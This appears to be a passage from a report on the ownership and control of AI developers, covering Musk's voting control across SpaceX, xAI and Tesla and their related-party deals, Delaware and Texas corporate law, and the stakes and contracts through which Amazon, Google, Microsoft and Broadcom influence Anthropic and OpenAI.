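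Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control mainly to carry out plans they believe will make the company far more valuable, rather than for private benefits. Investors may not yet understand or believe in such a plan, and if they can dismiss the founder, they may do so before it has had time to work. Control protects him from their honest mistakes, and if he is right, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani point to Henry Ford, who fell out with the investors in his early car companies before he succeeded with one he could control. By this argument, courts should stop controllers from taking the company's money but should not let shareholders overrule a business plan.

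In 2006 Mark Zuckerberg refused Yahoo's offer of $1 billion for Facebook, which two of his investors had been inclined to take. The example supports founder control, but such stories are a biased sample because few people write about founders who used their votes to refuse a good offer and then failed.

Much of the dispute is about whether outsiders can tell a vision from an indulgence, and often they cannot. Reality Labs could be either. Through his 13.5 per cent stake in Meta, Zuckerberg bore about $2.8 billion of its $21 billion cost in 2025, before tax. Few people would knowingly pay that for prestige, so he probably believes in the project. His stake gives him a strong reason not to waste money deliberately, but it does not help him notice if he is wrong. At a company building AI, an honest error may also harm people who own no shares, and neither side of the dispute counts their losses.

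A ten-year limit on Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta would have expired in May 2022, when the company's shares had lost about half their value. Outside shareholders might well have ended his majority then. The price fell further that autumn, to less than $100 a share, but in 2026 it was about six times as high. Goshen and Hamdani could reasonably argue that these investors would have given up too early. Bebchuk and Kastiel could reply that the recovery began after Zuckerberg made the job cuts investors had been asking for, and that he might have made them sooner if he had needed their votes.

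## SpaceX and xAI: one person in control of several companies

Elon Musk has about 82 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and the board cannot dismiss him without his consent. He is also chief executive of the car maker Tesla and owns about a fifth of it. Zuckerberg has comparable power at Meta, but Musk can also be on both sides of a deal between companies whose other shareholders differ.

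### From start-up to listed company

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, less than five months after he bought Twitter, which he renamed X. xAI used posts on X to train its chatbot, Grok. Over the next three years, Musk's companies invested in one another and then merged.

| Date | Deal | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys X | $33 billion in xAI stock |
| July 2025 | SpaceX invests in xAI | $2 billion |
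| January 2026 | Tesla invests in xAI | $2 billion |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI, including X | $250 billion in SpaceX stock |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX shares start trading | $135 a share, or $1.77 trillion for the company |

*How xAI became part of a listed company.*

TaxProf Blog (2026) gives the price of X as $33 billion. Mercer Capital's *All in the Family* values xAI and X together at $125 billion after their merger, and questions how independent their boards were when they agreed the terms. The accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treat both mergers as deals between companies "under common control".

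SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares in June and raised $75 billion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). It was the largest American offering until Anthropic's in November. Before the sale, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds. Some would pay for radio spectrum, and some would repay debt linked to X, xAI's investors and Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by a SpaceX director. That left less than $18 billion for new AI infrastructure.

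### Votes, directors and the rule on removal

Like Meta, SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. According to its June prospectus (*S-1/A#2*), Musk would have 849 million Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares after the offering. That is about 46 per cent of the company's shares and 82.4 per cent of its votes, a wedge of 36 points. The prospectus also gives him 84.4 per cent of the votes when it includes 350 million shares he has an option to buy.

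Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned, and they carry about a fifth of the company's votes. He earns most of them only if SpaceX both reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend on an enormous amount of computing capacity in space. Without these shares, he would still control the company, with about 40 per cent of the equity and 78 per cent of the votes.

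Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Musk's majority of the total vote currently lets him choose the other three as well, so the separate right would matter mainly if he sold stock. Other people held about 384 million Class B shares at the time of the prospectus. If they kept them, Musk could reduce his stake to about 3 per cent of the company and still have the majority of Class B needed to choose five of the eight directors. By comparison, Zuckerberg needs just over 9 per cent of Meta for a majority of its votes.

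The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, objected to this arrangement in a letter to SpaceX (CII, 2026). It pointed out that Class B shareholders keep the right to elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists.

Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg before he replaced them. At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he has about 93 per cent of them. Bebchuk called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors could still vote against releasing a Grok model, but Musk would stay in his job and could replace them by written consent, without a shareholders' meeting.

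### What a shared controller can move

Suppose Musk owns a fraction a of one company and b of another, and the first gives the second a dollar for nothing. His wealth changes by b − a dollars. Electrek put his stakes in early 2026 at about 18 per cent of Tesla and 42 per cent of SpaceX. A dollar given by Tesla to SpaceX would make him about 24 cents richer and cost Tesla's other shareholders about 82 cents. If his stakes were equal, he would gain nothing from favouring either company. But he would also have no financial reason to bargain hard for either, and the other shareholders rely on someone to bargain for their company.

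Transfers between companies don't have to involve cash. In June 2024, CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI first. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on yet. If so, the change may have done Tesla little harm, but Musk was judging Tesla's need for the chips while also controlling the companies that received them. That month, Tesla shareholders sued him, alleging that he had breached his duty to Tesla by founding xAI and shifting resources to it (Hawkins, *Tesla investors sue Elon Musk for launching a rival AI company*).

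Earlier that year, Musk had written that he wanted about 25 per cent of Tesla's votes before making it a leader in AI and robotics. Otherwise, he "would prefer to build products outside of Tesla", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Musk could threaten to resign, as an executive with one company can, but he could also threaten to take Tesla's most promising work to another company he already controlled.

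SpaceX's charter allows Musk and his other businesses to compete with SpaceX, and it allows him to direct many business opportunities elsewhere without offering them to SpaceX first. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that it had not settled the financial terms or the ownership of intellectual property for two joint projects with Tesla: Macrohard, which develops AI software, and Terafab, a planned chip factory.

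Some of the dealings look like ordinary trade. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, and most of its purchases from Tesla in early 2026 were large batteries, which data centres need. The largest contracts are with Valor, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. An xAI subsidiary agreed to pay Valor a total of about $20.2 billion under three leases for computing equipment, and SpaceX guarantees the payments. Gracias also sits on the committee that considers director nominations and executive pay. The audit committee now reviews such deals, but Musk can also remove its two initial members, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, at will.

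### Tesla's investment in xAI

In July 2025 Musk promised Tesla's shareholders a vote on investing in xAI, and said Tesla would have invested long ago if it had been up to him. Fortune (2025) reported the promise along with SpaceX's own $2 billion investment in xAI. SpaceX had little business reason to invest, since it used Grok only for some customer support at Starlink, its satellite internet service.

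Tesla's shareholders voted in November 2025 on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were for the proposal and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43 per cent in favour. The vote was advisory and did not bind the directors, and on 16 January 2026 Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock. Tesla said it had invested on the same market terms as other investors, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). The shareholders' lawsuit over the founding of xAI was still under way.

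The xAI stock that Tesla bought for $2 billion became 19 million SpaceX shares, which were worth $2.56 billion at the June offer price, a gain of 28 per cent in five months. The gain supports the directors' judgment of the price. But if the plaintiffs are right that Musk should have built xAI inside Tesla, Tesla's shareholders paid for a small stake in a business that should have been theirs.

### Who set the price of the xAI merger

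SpaceX exchanged 0.1433 of its shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company.

SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* reports that the deal valued each xAI share at $75.46. At that price, the $2 billion Tesla had invested a few weeks earlier would have bought 26.5 million xAI shares. These would convert into 3.8 million SpaceX shares, or 19 million after SpaceX's five-for-one split in May, which matches Tesla's holding in the prospectus. The merger therefore valued xAI shares at the price Tesla had paid.

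*Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal* (Singh, 2026) reports that SpaceX shares sold in late 2025 at a price that valued the company at about $800 billion. The merger valued SpaceX a quarter higher and gave xAI's investors no premium. By these measures the terms favoured SpaceX's other owners, which counts against Electrek's description of the deal as a bailout of xAI.

But the January price may have been too high. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. Suppose xAI was really worth $100 billion and SpaceX $1 trillion. SpaceX's old owners would then have 80 per cent of a $1.1 trillion company, or $880 billion, and would have lost $120 billion. With 42 per cent of SpaceX and, say, half of xAI, Musk would lose $50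 billion on the first stake and gain $60 billion on the second, leaving him about $10 billion better off. SpaceX's other owners would lose about $70 billion. An independent negotiator for SpaceX would therefore have had good reason to question a price for xAI that benefited Musk.

SpaceX and xAI had separate law firms, though xAI's firm had already worked on several of Musk's deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk's SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026). The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of directors and officers, noted that because both companies were private, Musk could in effect set their relative values and close the deal before telling investors. He announced the merger on the day it took effect. Listed companies with a common controller would normally have used independent committees and outside advisers, disclosed their boards' deliberations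 and held a shareholder vote.

Outside shareholders who disliked the terms could not sell on a stock exchange, and suing would have been hard. Musk's side had set up two new companies in Nevada twelve days earlier to carry out the deal. Nevada law presumes that a controller has done nothing wrong if a committee of disinterested directors approves a conflicted transaction, and directors are generally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law. The merger may also have been exempt from the usual notice to competition authorities. Consilium Law writes that the exemption applies if the same person controls both companies under the federal definition, but could not confirm that Musk met that test.

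### Delaware's rules for controllers

Delaware's courts developed the best-known answer to this kind of conflict, "entire fairness" review. Under it, a controller with an interest on both sides of a deal may have to prove that the process and the price were fair.

Musk went through such a review over Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase of SolarCity in 2016. His cousins had founded SolarCity, he was its chairman, and it had $1.5 billion of debt. Tesla never formed an independent committee to negotiate the deal. Musk won the case, but only after a judge had examined the evidence on price. According to JD Supra, the court criticised Tesla's failure to keep Musk out of the negotiations but found that the deal had not harmed the company financially.

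A controller can avoid this review by giving the decision to people without a conflict. The controller can have a committee of independent directors negotiate the deal, or require approval from a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court held in a case about the dating company Match Group that controllers generally needed both to avoid the review. The law firm Klehr Harrison (2026) describes the concern this wider review caused among companies.

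The legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. For most deals with a controller, approval by either an informed committee or a vote of disinterested shareholders is now enough, but a buyout that takes the company private still needs both. A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the law in a suit over Clearway's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, including its application to many earlier deals. The law firm Skadden (2026) notes that a controller who follows the procedure is now protected from damages and from court orders to change the deal.

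The change matters because committee members may owe their board seats to the controller, which can make it harder for them than for outside shareholders to refuse a bad price. If either procedure is enough, the controller will usually choose the committee. Delaware's legislators were also worried about losing companies to other states, which Bell, Kristy and colleagues call "DExit" in *Open for Business*. Musk had given them reason to worry by moving both SpaceX and Tesla to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

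### Suing SpaceX in Texas

Texas law makes it much harder for shareholders to challenge a controller. SpaceX has used a 2025 state law to require that anyone suing on the company's behalf own at least 3 per cent of its shares, alone or with others. At the offer price, that was about $53 billion of stock. A shareholder of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation needs only $2 million of stock to sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance interests. Among the holders listed in SpaceX's prospectus, only Musk and Gracias's funds own at least 3 per cent.

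Shareholders who reach the threshold must also show that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. An unfairly low price would not be enough by itself. SpaceX's bylaws rule out juries and class actions, and send disputes to a specialist Texas court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer the case. To put an ordinary proposal to a vote, a shareholder needs 3 per cent and must solicit support from holders of 67 per cent of the voting power. At Meta, a pension plan with a far smaller holding can put a proposal to a vote, although Zuckerberg can vote it down.

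Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law, told TechCrunch (*Forget 'TechnoKing'*, 2026) that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit". She said Delaware had previously allowed founders extra votes, but its courts had scrutinized those founders more closely.

SpaceX may not be able to enforce all of this. A federal judge has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but the rules on arbitration and class actions are untested. SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that a court might reject its attempt to keep even federal securities claims in the Texas court. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a challenge and warn that banning class actions could leave the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

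### The proposed merger with Tesla

A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would have more checks than the xAI deal because both companies are now listed. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that both boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore it. Musk supports the idea but sits on neither committee. *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) reports that he called himself a "conflicted party".

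Musk can approve the deal for SpaceX with his own votes. At Tesla, the deal needs a majority of all outstanding shares, so a share whose owner doesn't vote counts against it. If Musk votes his 20 per cent in favour, he needs another 30 per cent of the company, or three-eighths of the shares he does not own. A rule requiring a majority of those other shares would be harder to meet and a better test of whether shareholders without a conflict of interest like the price.

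Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*, relayed a report that the companies could agree on a deal by the end of the year. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said at the company's annual meeting on 3 December that advisers were still working on the deal. The companies had not settled terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

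A completed merger would give Tesla and SpaceX the same shareholders, so moving chips or engineers between them would no longer benefit one company's shareholders at the expense of the other's. But unlike SpaceX's shareholders, Tesla's can currently outvote Musk, and they would lose that power unless they negotiated stronger voting rights in the combined company.

### The case for unified control

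Musk's defenders can argue that his control lets the companies move quickly. xAI built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in about four months in 2024. When xAI later needed far more money, SpaceX could provide it without the months of negotiation that two independent companies would need. The portfolio manager and the finance professor Chittum interviewed about the Tesla deal also expected savings from sharing engineers and research budgets. Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control fits data centres in orbit, which most boards would probably have rejected.

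Speed also has drawbacks. By the time of The D&O Diary's review, about half of xAI's twelve co-founders had left, and regulators were investigating after Grok spread sexualised images. A slower company might have caught the problem with Grok before release.

Another defence is that investors knew what they were buying. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Musk would control the board, that he might compete with the company and that suing would be difficult, and investors still bought $75 billion of stock. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, investors should have paid less for shares with these drawbacks, so Musk and the other existing owners bore the cost.

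This is a good answer to complaints about voting rights from people who bought SpaceX shares in June, but a weaker one to complaints about later deals, because buyers could not price in a merger whose terms did not yet exist. Tesla's longer-standing shareholders have an even stronger complaint, because many of them invested before xAI existed, when Tesla's chief executive was promoting the company as an AI business.

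### DeepSeek, a developer its founder mostly owns

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has much less separation between ownership and control. According to Chinese company records from 2024, its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84 per cent of it, mostly through holding entities. With that stake, he would bear about 84 cents of every dollar DeepSeek wasted, though any later sale of stock to outside investors would have reduced his share. High-Flyer, the hedge fund firm he co-founded, provided DeepSeek's early money and chips. DeepSeek therefore also benefited from dealings between companies with a shared controller, but few other owners could lose by them.

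No outside shareholder can overrule Liang, but the Chinese government can. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow state content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei instead of Nvidia, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips had delayed the model. This kind of pressure serves the government's own aims, such as independence from American suppliers, which may have little to do with whether a model is safe for its users.

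## Investors and cloud suppliers with large stakes and few votes

Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic but cannot elect any of its directors. Microsoft received 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025 but cannot appoint a director there. The three companies' shareholdings therefore overstate their say over the two boards. The shareholdings also leave out the power the companies have through contracts, under which they supply computing power, sell the developers' models, lend money and hold back funding until a developer meets a target.

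| Investor and developer | Share of the equity | Directors it appoints | Largest known contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7% (November 2026) | None | At least $110 billion of cloud services, 2026 to 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% (November 2026) | None | At least $114 billion of computing, to 2033 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% (October 2025) | None | Licence to OpenAI's models to 2032; capped share of its revenue |
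| Broadcom in Anthropic | Small | None | $125.2 billion chip lease; up to $42 billion in loans |

*Stakes of four suppliers in the developers they supply.*

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus, updated two days before its listing, projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). At the offer price, the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Both companies hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires one.

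That exception gives them a narrow veto. Under Delaware law, a class of shareholders votes on any charter amendment that would harm the class's own rights, even if its stock is otherwise non-voting. Amazon and Google probably hold most of the Class N shares, so together they could block an amendment that weakened those shares' rights. They could not use this vote to choose a chief executive or stop a model's release.

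Amazon's stake could also grow. From 2023 to 2025 it invested $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for stock, and in 2026 it bought $10 billion of non-voting stock (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)). The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the $83 offer price, each dollar lent at the $2.09 rate converts into nearly $40 of stock. Amazon has converted only some of the notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent.

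Amazon's notes count as debt until Amazon converts them, so a list of Anthropic's shareholders in June 2026 would have left them out. Amazon valued the notes at $97.9 billion, as the Chinese financial journalist 董 (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*. They can convert into up to 1.84 billion shares in total, worth $152.8 billion at the offer price (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*).

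Suppliers bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing and received 313 million shares, or about 2 per cent of the company. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, and the rest came from Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia had also committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Microsoft $5 billion.

### Funding that depends on targets

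In April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion only if Anthropic reached certain milestones (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Rijo found that the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus allow Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Amazon's further funding, of which $15 billion was still available in June, depends on amounts of computing capacity.

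Anthropic redacted revenue targets, capacity figures, chip prices and several of the prices at which loans convert into stock. American securities rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Outsiders can therefore see that Google attached conditions to its money, but not how close Anthropic is to failing to meet them.

Conditions like these can affect a decision about safety even if no one at Google raises the subject. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for four months, loses $2 billion in earnings and misses a target that would have released $5 billion from Google. Google would have received stock or notes for the $5 billion, so missing it is not a loss in the same sense as the lost earnings. But directors voting on the delay would know that Anthropic would have to raise that money elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms and soon after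 disappointing its investors.

The listing weakened Google's position. Anthropic raised about $118 billion from the offering and the private sale, nearly four times the amount that Google could hold back. Yet it had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast and the payments are spread over many years, but the company will probably need outside money again.

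### Limits on the size of a stake

Nolan reports from court documents that Google's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 15 per cent. If Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing would have taken it past an ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares under the agreement, and a note for the rest of the money. The cap therefore doesn't limit how much Anthropic can owe Google.

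Amazon's notes also have a cap, which limits conversion to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "partially diluted" equity, but 董 writes that Amazon may waive it. Amazon held 14.7 per cent after the listing, so either it waived the cap or the two percentages are based on different share counts. Because Amazon can waive the cap, it does little to protect Anthropic. The cap may exist for Amazon's benefit, since larger holdings can bring different accounting rules and more attention from competition authorities.

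### Exclusive computing contracts

Microsoft had stronger contractual power over OpenAI than Amazon or Google has had over Anthropic. It was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025, when the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up that right in the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

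Microsoft kept an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, which soon caused a dispute. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider partnership. Microsoft considered suing both companies because it thought their cloud deal infringed its rights, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Quartz (2026). OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that the original terms had limited OpenAI's access to business customers.

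OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter in April on terms set out in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and products launch first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. In exchange for ending exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

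OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though the payments are now capped and will expire from 2030 (heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*). Unlike a shareholding, this gives Microsoft a claim on revenue rather than profit. If OpenAI took in $10 billion in a year and spent $15 billion, it would have no profit to share, but Microsoft would still receive $2 billion, unless the payments reached the cap.

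For several years, OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to choose its suppliers and sales channels, although Microsoft had no vote on the board. OpenAI's board could have outvoted a director appointed by Microsoft, but it could not vote away an exclusivity clause, so OpenAI had to buy its release.

### Anthropic's suppliers and sales channels

Anthropic buys computing from several competing suppliers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. When Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round in May, it called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. But it had also signed deals for Google's chips and for capacity in the data centres of SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. If one supplier made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could move some of its work to another.

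Anthropic could not switch suppliers quickly. A developer has to adapt its software to each type of chip, and new data centres take years to plan and fill. Anthropic's contracts also commit it to minimum spending. Having several suppliers therefore helps it more in negotiating its next contract than in a dispute over a model it wants to train next month.

The cloud companies also handle sales to many of Anthropic's customers. Their marketplaces bill the customers, collect the money and pass it on to Anthropic after deducting fees. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through these marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

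This gives them commercial influence. A cloud company can promote a rival's model in its marketplace, raise its fee or decide which features to support. Removing Claude altogether would annoy its customers, who could buy it from one of the other two, so the company can credibly threaten only smaller changes.

### Access to models and code

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, although the April agreement made it non-exclusive. A licence lets an investor keep using the technology even if it falls out with the people who built it. Satya Nadella described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them" in an interview on 20 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board agreed to take Altman back.

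The licence could also weaken a check on OpenAI's releases. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, but if Microsoft's rights already cover that model, the halt works only if it also binds Microsoft. Microsoft has its own reasons to avoid a dangerous release and would probably respect the decision in most cases, but it answers to its shareholders, not to the foundation.

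### Loans repaid through chip leases

Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, supplies chips to Anthropic, arranges for their lease and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. The loans could cover about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

Anthropic never receives this money in cash. A subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter, and Anthropic can issue notes to Broadcom instead of paying it. The notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Interest compounds quarterly, so a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at 9 per cent, or $1.9 billion at 13 per cent. Broadcom may be able to exchange notes for Anthropic shares.

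Lenders gain power mainly when a borrower is in trouble. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained in a 1992 paper why a contract might let the entrepreneur make decisions while the business does well but give that right to the investor when it does badly. Anthropic's lease somewhat resembles this arrangement. Certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the loans that would have helped pay them. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. Anthropic disclosed that Broadcom's combination of roles creates "potential conflicts of interest".

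A lender in that position could demand cheaper operations, faster sales or the right to approve new spending in return for waiting, even without a board seat. So far there is no public sign that Broadcom has made such a demand, and Anthropic did not expect to issue the notes before its listing.

Broadcom is also heavily exposed to Anthropic. A separate company is borrowing $63 billion to buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom guarantees part of the equipment's later value, up to the amount owed to the lenders with first claim on it. Campbell and Pau, reporting for The Information, called a similar guarantee on a $35 billion order a risky way to increase demand for Broadcom's chips. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a customer and might have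 to compensate the lenders if nobody else wanted the chips. It therefore has good reason both to be patient over a minor breach and to dislike a long pause in Anthropic's growth.

### The UK's test of material influence

Competition authorities have investigated whether arrangements like these amount to control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law. The next level is de facto control, where a company decides the other's policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

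The CMA's guidance treats a holding of more than 25 per cent of the votes as likely to give material influence, because such a holder can block resolutions that need a three-quarters majority. The CMA may also examine holdings of 15 per cent or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It considers board seats, the investor's expertise, and whether the company depends on the investor for money or supplies. The test is therefore well suited to cloud partnerships, where voting shares are a poor measure of influence.

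| Partnership | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No review, because Anthropic was too small in the UK |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later rise to de facto control |

*The CMA's decisions on three AI partnerships.*

In the Amazon case, the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, so its decision is not evidence that Amazon lacked it. Anthropic's annual UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the two companies did not together meet the alternative test, which requires a 25 per cent share of some market.

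The CMA decided the Alphabet case on the question of influence, concluding that Google had not acquired the ability to materially influence Anthropic's policy. It considered Google's non-voting stake and financing together with its supply of computing power and its sale of Anthropic's models. Google had no board seat, and Anthropic could buy computing power and sell Claude elsewhere.

The Microsoft case took longest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman's return. It believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019, which was too long ago to review. The CMA decided that this influence had not since grown into de facto control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's computing by early 2025. It had still found a high degree of influence, which it had no new legal grounds to review,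 though news reports often described the decision as a clearance. The European Commission, whose test requires lasting control, had already concluded in 2024 that the partnership was not a merger.

Some of the facts behind these decisions are now out of date. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The UK's turnover threshold, which Parliament raised to £100 million in January 2025, is less than half of one per cent of that. Parliament also added a test for very large companies that can apply even when the two businesses do not compete. If Amazon or Google converted more notes or bought more stock today, Anthropic's size would almost certainly not prevent a review.

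It is less certain whether the CMA would find material influence. Google's stake in Anthropic and its contracts with the company have grown enormously since 2024, which supports such a finding. But Anthropic now depends less on any one supplier, because it has added others and raised more than $100 billion from the stock market. At OpenAI, the end of exclusivity has probably reduced Microsoft's influence, even though Microsoft's stake is now above the 25 per cent threshold.

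### What US officials found

On 17 January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. For the study, the FTC used its power to demand documents from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing.

The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of revenue. They also had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, which varied between partnerships, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other companies to get chips and skilled engineers.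 The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

According to Anthropic's filings, Amazon had invested $18 billion in the company by June 2026, while Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, about six times as much. Amazon would earn revenue from that contract even if its Anthropic stock became worthless, as long as Anthropic could pay.

Microsoft may also have responded to the inquiries before they ended. It gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while American and European officials were examining the partnership. It kept its contracts, which had given it far more influence than the seat.

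### Investors in rival developers

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, which develops its own models, bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned xAI. The venture capital firm Sequoia has backed OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

Developers worry that investors with stakes in several AI companies will pass on secrets. In evidence given in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Altman said that OpenAI had told investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors. The rule protects OpenAI's information, but an investor with several stakes may then know less about each company and be less able to question its leaders.

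Economists have a different concern, which they call common ownership. A shareholder who owns two competitors gains little when one takes customers from the other, and may prefer both to charge high prices. In 2000 Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a way to measure this that separates financial interests from control. For each investor, let a be its share of a company's profits, b its share of a rival's profits, and γ its degree of control over the first company. The weight that the first company's managers give to a dollar of the rival's profit, compared with a dollar of their own, is

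w = (γ₁b₁ + γ₂b₂ + …) / (γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + …).

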